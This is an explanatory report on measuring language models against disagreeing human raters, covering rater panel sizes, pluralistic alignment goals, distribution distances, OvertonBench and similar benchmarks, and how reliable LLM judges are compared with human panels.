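A distance between distributions needs more raters because a few answers can't show what the distribution is. Take the joke about a colleague's baldness, which 60% of a population would call acceptable. One model predicts exactly 60%. Another always answers "acceptable". Total variation is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other, so the true distances from the population are 0 and 0.4. The distances measured against a panel are different:

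| Raters per item | Expected distance, model that predicts 60% | Expected distance, model that always answers "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

With one rater, the panel's distribution is always 100% or 0%, and the model that predicts the true distribution is far from both. Even over ten thousand such items, the worse model would score better almost every time. Adding items reduces random error but doesn't remove the distortion from having so few raters per item.

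The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* understate this problem, because model B was a noisy copy of A and never gained anything by matching the majority. In one set of runs with 2,500 ratings, Pandita and colleagues found that accuracy scored the better model higher 86% of the time with one rater per item, 65% with ten and 41% with 100. Each simulated model also answered every item as many times as there were raters, so taking its most common answer corrected B's scattered mistakes and let it catch up with A. Total variation scored the better model higher 86% of the time with one rater, 77% with ten and 87% with 250, so these figures alone give little reason to add raters.

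Some metrics fall between the two. Homan and colleagues studied "wins", the number of items on which one model is closer than the other to the human average. If the two models' errors on an item are 0.10 and 0.12, and more raters would change the first to 0.11, the same model still wins. Extra ratings on that item are mostly wasted, so the team recommends more items for counting wins. It recommends more raters for measuring the average size of the errors, because every small change affects that average.

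*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of translation quality, found that system rankings were consistently more stable with one rating for each of $n$ documents than with two ratings for each of half as many. This seems to contradict the advice to add raters, but the comparison stopped at two ratings per document. The goal was also to rank systems, not to recover a distribution of opinion, which would take more than two ratings.

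### Keeping track of who rated what

The simulations so far treat each rating as if it came from a different person. Homan and colleagues note that this is valid for a large pool in which each rater judges at most one item. In practice, people rate dozens of items and bring the same severity and opinions to each one. If 50 people each rate 50 items, the 2,500 ratings reflect only 50 points of view.

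Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of that assumption. They drew repeatedly from real ratings with rater identifiers instead of fitting distributions. For DICES, in which 123 people rated all 350 conversations, they picked a set of raters and kept it for every item. For the Toxicity data, in which the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch, they picked batches and then raters within each batch. They compared both with a version that picked new raters for every item and so ignored which ratings came from the same person.

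The table gives the smallest budget needed to detect the better model, with the best number of raters per item in brackets. The gap is the share of model B's answers that the team altered at random. "Distance" is the average absolute difference between the models' and the raters' distributions.

| Dataset and metric | Gap | New raters for every item | Same raters across items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 30% | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
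| DICES, accuracy | 20% | 25,000 (20) | More than 50,000 |
| DICES, distance | 30% | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| DICES, distance | 20% | 1,000 (80) | 2,500 (100) |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 30% | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 20% | 1,000 (1) | 5,000 (1) |
| Toxicity, distance | 30% | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |
| Toxicity, distance | 20% | 1,000 (8) | 2,500 (10) |

Tracking the raters never lowered the required budget in these comparisons and usually raised it. The size of the increase is uncertain because the team tried only nine budgets, including 500, 1,000 and 2,500. An apparent rise from 500 to 2,500 could be a true increase of anywhere from twofold to tenfold. For DICES, the team tried at most 100 raters per item, so the best number could be higher.

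The DICES rows also complicate the rule that accuracy benefits more from extra items than from extra raters. Accuracy did best on DICES with 20 or 40 raters per item, even when the simulation ignored who the raters were, whereas *Forest vs Tree* had recommended one rater per item for the same dataset. The later study is more trustworthy on this point because it draws on actual ratings, but the disagreement shows how much such recommendations depend on the simulator.

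Neither simulation covers the problem in the emoji benchmark. Model B's errors were random, so no rater had a reason to prefer its answers. When people rate the systems' outputs directly, they may consistently prefer one system's style, and a budget that ignores those preferences will be too small.

### Starting with a pilot

A designer who doesn't know the variance components can first estimate them from a small crossed study, as Sadab and Sakhawat recommend. Their own benchmark shows that three raters are too few for this. In Kishore's simulated example, the estimated variance in severity among three model raters was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A designer would do better to spend the same money on more raters and fewer items, such as 12 people and 25 prompts, and to calculate the final panel size for both the middle and the high end of the system-by-rater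 variance estimate.

A panel large enough for a stable ranking may still be too small for other purposes. Ten randomly chosen raters have a 60% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population, so a benchmark that looks for small opinion groups, as OvertonBench does, needs a larger panel.

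## What should a model be compared with when people disagree?

A large enough panel shows how widely people's answers vary, but not what a model should do about the variation. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) described three possible goals, which later evaluations have adopted.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to read out a joke about a colleague's baldness at their leaving party. Suppose also that 60% of people would answer "yes", 30% "only if the colleague jokes about it too", and 10% "no".

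- Overton pluralism means covering the range of reasonable views. The chatbot would explain all three answers in its reply.
- Steerable pluralism means following a specified view faithfully. If the user asked what someone who objects to jokes about people's bodies would advise, the chatbot would answer "no" and give that person's reasons.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a population does. If a thousand users asked for a one-line answer, about 600 would get "yes", 300 "only if the colleague jokes about it too" and 100 "no".

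"Overton" comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They don't say how large a swath has to be. Popular errors, such as the Guatemalan townspeople's belief about polio, can also count as reasonable if enough people agree with them. Designers may exclude answers on other grounds, such as safety, so someone still has to judge which popular views to leave out.

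The goals suit different products. Sorensen and colleagues recommend the Overton goal for advice, where a confident one-sided reply could sway the user. Steering suits tools that people customise, such as writing assistants, and matching a distribution suits simulated surveys. Each goal also carries a risk. If designers define the Overton window badly, a chatbot may give fringe claims the same standing as well-supported ones. Steering a model with broad labels such as "older people" can produce stereotypes. A model that matches a population's distribution of opinions will repeat a harmful opinion more often if more people hold it.

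### Why success at one goal doesn't establish another

A chatbot that always explains all three views meets the Overton goal, but its replies don't show how common each view is. A chatbot whose answers match the percentages gives one view at a time, so 90% of users who ask once don't see the objection to the joke. A user would have to ask 22 times to have a 90% chance of getting "no" at least once. A chatbot that can argue any view on request may still answer "yes" whenever nobody specifies a view.

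The same method can help a model with both goals. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared book reviews written by language models with reviews written by people. Telling a model to write as different people covered more of the topics that people raised, and came closer to how often they raised them, than just making its word choice more random. With this method, Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics. But every model's coverage was considerably lower for whole perspectives, which combine several topics. A coverage figure therefore means little without an explanation of how finely the views were divided.

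### Whose answers count?

A claim about pluralism also needs a reference population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works and sorted possible references into whole populations, countries or regions, and subgroups. Only 29 met their requirement of stating both a goal and a group of real people to measure it against.

A model's answers can look close to human opinion or far from it, depending on which people they are compared with. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) compared PaLM, a 2022 Google model, with World Values Survey respondents in several countries. On whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours, PaLM was closest to respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those in the Netherlands. A developer who said only that PaLM "reflects human values" on this question would leave out whose values it was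 closest to.

To make such comparisons, researchers need a distance between two sets of percentages. One is total variation, the share of answers that would have to change:

$$TV(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

Here $P(y)$ is the share of people who give answer $y$, and $Q(y)$ is the model's share. The result is 0 if the shares match exactly and 1 if the people and the model have no answers in common.

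Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each set with the average of the two, $M=\frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$JS(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_y\left[P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{M(y)}+Q(y)\log_2\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}\right]$$

KL divergence compares $P$ with $Q$ directly, so it becomes infinite if people give an answer that the model never gives. Averaging avoids this because $M$ gives some probability to every answer that either side gives. With base-2 logarithms, Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1. Some papers report its square root or use another base, so Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state which version they used.

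Either distance can be zero for a population while being large for every group in it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose between A and B, and the model reverses their preferences:

| | People choosing A | Model choosing A | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.28 for each group but 0 for the two groups combined. A developer who checked only the combined figure would report a perfect match, even though the model is badly wrong about both groups.

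When every group is checked separately, the percentages are less precise for the smaller groups. If 80% of the 50 people surveyed from a group choose A, the true figure for that group could easily be ten points higher or lower. A model that differs from the survey result by five points may therefore be at least as close to the true figure as the survey is. Wu and Bodhwani recommend publishing group sizes and margins of error along with the model's distance from each group.

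### When a small distance hides a missing answer

Suppose 70% of people choose one answer, 20% choose a second and 10% choose a third. The first model in this table is another example from Wu and Bodhwani, and the other two are invented for comparison.

| Model's answers | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 30%, 0% | 0.10 | 0.057 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.30 | 0.067 |

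A model that never gives the minority's answer has the same total variation distance from people's answers as one that gives it exactly as often as people do. Jensen–Shannon divergence distinguishes those two models, but the model with the missing answer still scores slightly better than the one that gives all three answers in the wrong proportions. Which of these is worse depends on the purpose. A pollster may care most about the proportions, while a company testing for complaints needs to know that one person in ten would object. Researchers can serve both by reporting the distance and, separately, any answer that people give but the model doesn't.

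Researchers need many samples to establish that a model doesn't give a particular answer. If a model gives an answer 10% of the time, there is about a 12% chance that 20 samples won't include it. They can instead read the model's probabilities for each option, or ask it to estimate what percentage of people would choose each one, but these methods may give different results. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that models are generally better at stating a population's percentages than at reproducing them in sampled answers. Accurate estimates therefore don't show that a model's sampled answers will match the public's.

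### A changed answer is not a faithful one

It's easy to show that a model responds to steering. A researcher tells it to answer as an older person, and the answers change. To show that they changed correctly, the researcher also needs to know how older people answer. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring how much closer the instruction brings the model to the group:

$$\Delta = D(M_0,H_g)-D(M_g,H_g)$$

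$D$ is a distance such as total variation, and $H_g$ is the distribution of answers from real members of the group. $M_0$ is the model's distribution of answers without the instruction, and $M_g$ is its distribution with the instruction.

Suppose 40% of people over 60 find the joke acceptable. A model answers "acceptable" 60% of the time without instructions, and 10% of the time when told to answer as someone over 60. The change is in the right direction but too large, so the distance from the group's rate grows from 0.2 to 0.3, and $\Delta$ is −0.1. If the model had instead answered "acceptable" 25% of the time, $\Delta$ would be +0.05, an improvement, but its rate would still be 15 percentage points too low.

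A model can also be tested on questions where groups agree. If older and younger people both find a death threat unacceptable, a model that gives different answers for the two groups shows a difference that doesn't exist. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend rewording the instruction. If the answer changes when "someone over 60" is replaced with "a retired person", the model may be reacting to the phrase rather than representing the group.

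Whether a model should be compared with survey percentages depends on its instructions. Sorensen and colleagues point out that an ethical theory may allow only one faithful answer to a moral question, even though members of a population will still disagree. A single reply can therefore be right or wrong when a chatbot is told to apply a theory. But if it is told to speak for people over 60 and they are split 40–60, choosing a side would misrepresent them, so it needs to either describe the split or reproduce it over many replies.

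### Asking people whether a reply represents them

For the Overton goal, researchers have to find out which views people hold and whether a reply covers them. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, put both questions to people. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, of which 15 concern US politics and 45 come from PRISM and concern everyday values, such as whether piracy is theft. They recruited 1,208 people in the US, with a representative mix of ages, genders, ethnicities and political parties. Each person answered three questions, so each question had about 60 participants. For every question, a participant did the following:

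1. wrote a short statement of their own view;
2. read replies from eight language models and rated from 1 to 5 how far each reply represented that view;
3. voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other people.

The study collected 28,992 ratings of replies. The team used the votes to sort participants into groups with similar voting patterns, and treated each group as one viewpoint. A program tried many settings for each question and kept the grouping that separated participants best. A reply covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, which means "mostly represented". The coverage of model $M$'s reply to question $x$ is then

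$$\text{Coverage}(M,x)=\frac{1}{|W(x)|}\sum_{y\in W(x)}\mathbf{1}\{y\in M(x)\}$$

where $W(x)$ is the set of viewpoints and the bold $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for each viewpoint that the reply covers and 0 for the rest. The average over all questions is the model's OvertonScore.

The eight models' scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, so a typical reply covered about two in five viewpoints. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight replies covered it would raise the score to only 0.69. The ranking is less informative, because only Gemma 3-27B, in last place, differed significantly from the average, and the order depended on the topic. o4-mini came first on the political questions and second to last on the others, while DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the others.

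These eight models date from around early 2025 and are well behind current ones. The project page for Poole-Dayan and colleagues still listed only those eight in June 2026. An appendix to the paper adds GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but a language model predicted the ratings for those three.

On gun control, the method found six viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5% accepted the need for regulation but affirmed the constitutional right to bear arms. o4-mini's reply covered only these two viewpoints, so its coverage was 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its number of supporters, which gives 0.66. The other seven models scored zero on both versions.

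A zero means that no group gave any of those seven replies an average rating of 4. The replies could still have included the case for stricter laws. People may feel less well represented by a reply that also makes their opponents' case, so even an excellent summary of all six viewpoints could score zero. Poole-Dayan and colleagues treat 1.0 as the theoretical maximum, but they report no ratings of a reply that someone wrote to cover every viewpoint. Those ratings would show how much of the gap below 1.0 a model could realistically close.

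### How many people make a viewpoint?

Each question had about 60 participants, so the 5% with a mixed position on gun control were about three people. Some viewpoints were held by even fewer, because the program could create groups with a single member. On gay conversion therapy, it found 13 viewpoints among 61 participants, and the published weights imply that at least 11 of those viewpoints belonged to one person each. o4-mini covered five of the 13 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two, so the large gap between their scores, 0.38 and 0.15, amounts to three people.

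One person can also change every model's score. Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about carbon emissions, on which 49 people wanted strict rules, eight opposed regulation and three wanted a balance. o4-mini covered only the view held by the 49 and Llama 4 Maverick only the view held by the three, so both scored 0.33. When views were weighted by their number of supporters, the scores were 0.82 and 0.05. The paper's full results list four viewpoints for what appears to be the same question, and the weights imply that the fourth had one supporter. Including that person's view lowers both unweighted scores to 0.25.

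OvertonBench can count a single participant as a viewpoint, but one person is not a "significant swath" of the population, so its viewpoints don't quite match Sorensen and colleagues' definition of the window. The weighted score reduces the influence of tiny groups, but it also lets a model ignore a real minority with little effect on its score. A minimum group size would work better but require more participants. A question would need about 400 participants for a 5% view to have 20 supporters.

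It's also uncertain whether the groups are distinct. Participants approved 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. Poole-Dayan and colleagues take this contrast as strong evidence that the groups represent real differences of opinion, but the evidence is weaker because the groups were formed from the same votes. Participants voted on as few as ten of the dozens of statements, so two people may have had only one or two votes in common. Forming the groups from half the votes and testing them on the other half would be a fairer check.

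The rule for coverage doesn't quite match its definition either. The paper defines a viewpoint as covered if a majority of the people who hold it feel represented, but the benchmark requires an average rating of at least 4. If five people rate a reply 4, 4, 4, 2 and 1, most of them feel mostly represented, but the average is 3, so the viewpoint doesn't count as covered. An average of 4 requires at least half the group to rate the reply 4 or 5, because everyone else gives it at most 3. Following the written definition would therefore raise the scores or leave them unchanged, except where a group splits exactly in half.

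The cut-off also affects large and small groups differently. A reply that covered only the largest viewpoint on every question would have a weighted score of 0.524, and seven of the eight models scored below that. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large groups may be noisier. But an average over many people varies less than an average over a few, which may be why large groups miss the cut-off. Suppose each participant has a 30% chance of rating a reply 5, a 30% chance of rating it 4, and a 20% chance each of rating it 3 or 2. The expected average is 3.7. A group of one will reach the cut-off 60% of the time, but a group of 36 will reach it only about 6% of the time, even though the reply represents both equally well.

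When the team tried cut-offs from 3.6 to 4.0, the top three models stayed the same, but the typical rank correlation with the original order was 0.64, so about five of the 28 pairs of models changed places. The team concluded that the ranking was highly robust, but these changes are another reason not to read much into the order of the models. They matter little for the main finding that coverage is incomplete.

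### Neutral replies can leave people out

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their results with Model Slant, an earlier study in which people judged whether models' replies favoured Democrats or Republicans. For the seven models and 15 questions included in both studies, models that seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (r = −0.41). The team's explanation is that a bland, centrist reply can seem neutral while omitting minority views, and a reply that includes many views can seem biased.

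The explanation is plausible, but seven models are too few to establish a trade-off. If the two scores were unrelated, seven models would still show a correlation at least this strong more than a third of the time. A slanted reply can also gain coverage by agreeing with a large group, as o4-mini's reply on carbon emissions did when it argued for strict rules. It is safer to conclude that neutrality and coverage are different qualities, which even a correlation of zero would support. A developer who has tested one therefore still has to test the other.

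### Views that nobody holds

A chatbot could raise its coverage by listing every position it can generate. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity. If $O_H$ is the set of views that people hold and $O_M$ the set that the model presents, then

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_H|},\qquad \text{Validity}=\frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

In the leaving party example, people hold three views. A reply that presents those three and three more that nobody holds has 100% coverage and 50% validity. A reply that presents only "yes" has 33% coverage and 100% validity. OvertonBench measures only coverage, so it doesn't penalise a reply for including views nobody holds unless they make people feel less well represented.

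Repeating a view also pads a reply. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained models with rewards for covering people's views and for keeping the views distinct. Without the reward for distinctness, coverage stayed about the same, but the views in a reply overlapped much more. Models can't be relied on to detect this overlap, because *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark of arguments from online debates, found that they overestimate how many viewpoints a set of opinions contains.

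PLURALEVAL measures both coverage and validity without recruiting raters. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, collected about 1,200 discussions from three Reddit forums. Their program splits each comment into single opinions, groups similar opinions and writes a summary of each group. A language model then checks which summaries a chatbot's replies express. Coverage fell when the user's message revealed the user's belief, because the chatbots tended to leave out opposing opinions. This finding is useful because people often reveal what they think in everyday use. OvertonBench can't measure this effect because its questions don't include the user's opinion.

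The method's weak point is the matching. In reply to peer reviewers, Mundada and colleagues reported that two people checked 100 of the language model's decisions and agreed with 80% of them. In most of the errors, the model was too lenient, counting opinions as the same when they only shared a topic. This leniency helps a chatbot that touches vaguely on many topics more than one that states a few opinions precisely, though the team argues that comparisons between chatbots are unaffected because the leniency applies to all of them.

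The reviewers also asked for evidence that people see higher-scoring replies as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues answered that a person could judge this only by knowing every opinion in the discussion. OvertonBench avoids the problem by asking each participant only about their own view. A reviewer also noted that PLURALEVAL measures coverage by counting opinions across several replies to the same question, though a user normally reads only one. PLURALEVAL's reference population is whoever comments on those forums. Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to the platform.

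### Coverage in open-ended writing

Stories and ideas don't divide neatly into viewpoints, so Yang and colleagues compare whole texts. A program converts each text into a point, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The researchers then measure the share of human texts that have at least one model text within a set distance, which plays the role of coverage. The share of model texts within that distance of a human text plays the role of validity.

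In the paper's illustration, four people suggest uses for a rope: "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt". A model generates "Lasso cattle", "Create a swing" and "Use it as a lash". The model's answers cover three of the four human suggestions, and two of its three answers are close to a human suggestion.

Yang and colleagues then ask how well people would do on the same test. They set aside a second sample of human texts, as large as the model's, and measure how much of the first human sample the second one covers.

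| Task | Human texts covered by models | Human texts covered by other people | Model texts close to a human text | Other people's texts close to a human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 35.2% | 88.9% | 94.4% | 90.0% |
| Ten unrelated words | 38.6% | 89.4% | 97.7% | 93.0% |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 46.7% | 88.5% | 96.6% | 89.9% |

The models' texts were more likely than other people's to resemble something a person had written, but they covered at most about half as much of the range of human texts. The gap was largest for unusual human texts. Making the models' word choice more random raised their coverage of the uses people suggested for a rope from 21% to 50%, while the share of the models' suggestions that were close to a human one fell from 97% to 92%.

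Part of the gap may come from the set-up. The five models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and each received the same prompt repeatedly, whereas the human texts came from many people. Majer and colleagues' results suggest that telling the models to write as different people would have narrowed the gap. For the fan fiction, the human texts were stories and excerpts from a fan site, while the models had to write a complete story of 200 to 250 words. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effect of this mismatch from the models' tendencies.

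Closeness is also a rough guide to what a story contains. Two people and two language models judged a sample of matched texts. These judges rated 77% of the matched rope uses as clearly similar, but only 32% of the matched stories as having clearly similar events, compared with 11% of unmatched stories. Depending on the distance that counted as "close", the models being tested covered between 21% and 60% as many rope uses as people did, so the finding that they covered fewer is more dependable than the size of the gap.

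Yang and colleagues present the framework as a measure of distributional pluralism, but a high score wouldn't show that a model makes each suggestion as often as people do. One suggestion to lasso cattle covers every similar human suggestion, whether the model makes it once or a thousand times. The method also doesn't assess whether a text is reasonable, which the Overton goal requires.

The human comparison is still worth copying. Without it, a reader couldn't tell whether 35% was a poor result or the most that any sample of that size could cover. OvertonBench's closest equivalent is 0.17, the score for covering just one viewpoint per question. All eight models beat it, so they did better than a one-sided reply would, but this doesn't show how they compare with a person trying to present every side.

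## Can a language model stand in for human raters?

OvertonBench used 1,208 people to rate the replies of eight models, and testing a ninth the same way would require more human ratings. A model judge is much cheaper and faster, but whether it can replace people depends on what the evaluation uses their ratings for.

Suppose ten people rate the joke about a colleague's baldness from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (completely acceptable). Five choose 1 and five choose 5. A model judge that answers 3 predicts the average exactly, but it is two points out for every person. A judge that answers 1 half the time and 5 half the time reproduces the spread, but it can't tell who would give which rating. Claims about model judges therefore need different kinds of evidence:

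- To show that a judge predicts the average rating, researchers need ratings from a stated panel and an estimate of how well any judge could do against that panel.
- To show that it predicts a particular person's rating, they need ratings by that person that the judge hasn't seen. The judge also has to beat simple guesses, such as the person's usual rating.
- To show that it reproduces the spread, they need many human ratings per item, so that they can compare the two distributions, both overall and within groups.

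The usual test is a correlation between the judge's scores and people's average ratings, which is evidence only about the average.

### How high could any judge score?

A panel's averages contain noise, because another panel would have given slightly different ones. Even a judge that knew the exact population average for every item would not match one panel perfectly. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derived the highest correlation that such a judge could expect. If every item has $n$ raters and the same amount of noise, it is

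$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/n}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{true}}$ is the variance of the items' population averages, and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the variance of different people's ratings of the same item. If these variances are 0.5 and 1, the ceiling is 0.58 with one rater per item, 0.82 with four and 0.94 with sixteen.

The ceiling helps show whether a low correlation comes from a poor judge or from noisy ratings. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a model's scores correlated at only 0.26 with people's ratings. The ceiling for those ratings was 0.74, so noise explains only a small part of the shortfall. With a single rating per image, the ceiling would have been 0.37, and a correlation of 0.26 would have looked fairly good.

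Agreement between people is not the ceiling, although researchers often use it as one. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) explains that two individual ratings each contain more noise than an average does, so a program can agree with the average better than two people agree with each other. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) shows how large the difference can be when 80 people rate the fluency of second-language speakers:

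| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two individual raters | 0.39 |
| One rater and the average of all 80 | 0.62 |
| A perfect judge and the average of all 80 | 0.99 |

A model that scored 0.75 here would predict the average better than a typical rater does, but would still be far from the maximum. It might not predict individual raters well. By the same mathematics, even the perfect judge would correlate at only about 0.6 with a typical rater, and would need information about that rater to do better.

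The formula treats any difference between a rater and the average as noise, even when the difference comes from a firm conviction. A language model judge could therefore reach the ceiling on a set of jokes while mispredicting the ratings of everyone who objects to them.

### The same judge against two panels

A panel can also be reliable and still be the wrong standard. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had six versions of the language model Qwen2.5 rate the summaries in SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 news summaries written by 16 systems. The largest version had 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. A panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers had already rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and Narayanan compared the models' scores with each panel's average.

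| Correlation, averaged over the four qualities | Experts' average | Crowdworkers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model judge | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Largest model judge | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| One member of the panel, against the other members | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| The other panel's average | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The largest judge would seem fairly good to a developer who had only the experts' ratings, but useless to one who had only the crowdworkers'. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, so a flaw in the judge doesn't explain the gap. Noise doesn't explain it either, because the ceiling for the crowdworkers' averages was about 0.91, and correcting for noise leaves 0.04 almost unchanged.

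The experts' ceilings, between 0.85 and 0.98, are probably too high. The formula assumes that raters err independently, but the experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's scores before the second. Their Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds, but discussion of this kind can spread mistakes as well as correct them.

It is unclear what most of the crowdworkers' agreement was based on. Differences between the systems that wrote the summaries accounted for 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings, which is what chance would produce. Differences between the source articles accounted for 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings, compared with about 6% by chance.

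Narayanan looks for the cause in how the dataset's creators commissioned the ratings, but doesn't identify it. A clerical error could also be the cause, since the results would look much like these if someone had attached the crowdworkers' scores to the wrong summaries of the right articles. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing published alphas, but alpha doesn't depend on which summary a set of ratings belongs to, so that check could not reveal such an error.

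The study covers one dataset, one prompt and one family of models well behind current ones. Few datasets have two separate panels rating the same items, so nobody knows how often panels diverge this much. But this one case shows that a judge's agreement with one panel may not carry over to another. Cong and colleagues appear to have combined these two panels when they fitted a single Rasch scale to eight raters' summary ratings, which may help explain the large gaps their model left.

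### Nine models rate hate speech

A correlation can't show how a judge differs from people. Sachdeva and Boudol looked for these differences in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, where people answer ten questions about each online comment, from its sentiment to whether it calls for genocide. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same questions. For most comparisons, the researchers fixed each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at the values estimated from human ratings, then used the Rasch model to see where the language models' ratings differed from the human ones.

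The models ordered the comments much as people did. When Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from the models' ratings alone, its scores for 5,990 comments had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the human scores. That is good evidence that models can predict which comments people on average find more hateful.

All nine models also flagged hate more readily than the median human rater, though by very different amounts. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 were 1.09 logits apart, so Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring options were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable ones tended to flag less. The prompt also affected flagging, with MiniMax M2.5 flagging more readily, by 0.63 logits, when it answered one question at a time.

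The models differed from people in opposite directions on different questions, so subtracting a fixed amount from each model's ratings would not remove the differences. Even allowing for their general tendency to flag comments, the models were more likely than people to label a comment "hate speech", but less likely to say that it dehumanised a group or called for violence or genocide. About 88% of both people and models judged one comment about disabled people to be violent, but 75% of the people and only one of the nine models said that it called for mass killing. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the most severe questions more literally than people do.

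Their evidence about how models use the scale is less clear. On a working five-point scale, a comment should have to be more hateful to move a rating from "agree" to "strongly agree" than from "neither" to "agree". The models' thresholds were out of order for the questions about dehumanising, violence and genocide, even though the models' ratings for violence agreed closely (alpha 0.76). But the researchers had already reduced the same three questions to two options to make the scale work for human ratings, so the disorder may come from the questions rather than from anything peculiar to models.

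Reversing the order of the questions made most of the models flag less often. The change was statistically significant only for the four models that scored lowest on a general index of capability. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the less hateful of two neighbouring options rose by a factor of 1.84. The study has no human ratings in reverse order, so it doesn't show whether models are more sensitive to order than people are.

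The models also differed from the human scale in how they treated comments about particular groups. The difference was statistically significant in 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily than expected. A company that used one of these models to compare how much abuse two groups receive could mistake a difference in how readily the model flags comments for a difference in the amount of abuse.

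The ratings also varied less between models than between people. Krippendorff's alpha was higher among the nine models than among the human raters on nine of the ten questions. For the overall "hate speech" question, it was 0.86 among models and 0.66 among people. A developer who used the models' disagreement to estimate public disagreement would usually underestimate it.

### Fifty answers from one model

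A language model can judge consistently and still disagree with other judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose the better of two replies to each of 29 prompts, 50 times per prompt. On average, 86% of a judge's verdicts matched its most common verdict for that prompt. But the two judges' most common verdicts matched on only 22 of the 29 prompts (76%).

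The 86% reflects randomness from one run to the next, which more runs can average out. The 76% comes from comparing majorities of 50 verdicts, where most of that randomness is already gone, so the remaining disagreement is mainly a difference in the judges' leanings, which more runs won't remove. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-run verdict, but the 50-run verdict still reflects only one model's leanings.

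Setting the temperature to zero raised self-consistency to 97% for GPT-4o-mini and 92% for GPT-4.1-mini. Higher self-consistency doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, since a judge that always chose the longer reply would score 100%. The study can't show whether the judges became more accurate because it had no human verdicts on the 29 pairs. The pairs were also deliberately close in quality, which makes both kinds of disagreement more common than in an easier test.

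For the same reason, 50 samples from one model are not equivalent to a panel of 50 people. If 60% of a population accept the joke about baldness and a model accepts it in 80% of its samples, taking more samples will only estimate the 80% more precisely. An individual sample for one joke also isn't linked to any particular sample for the next, whereas a person would bring the same views to both.

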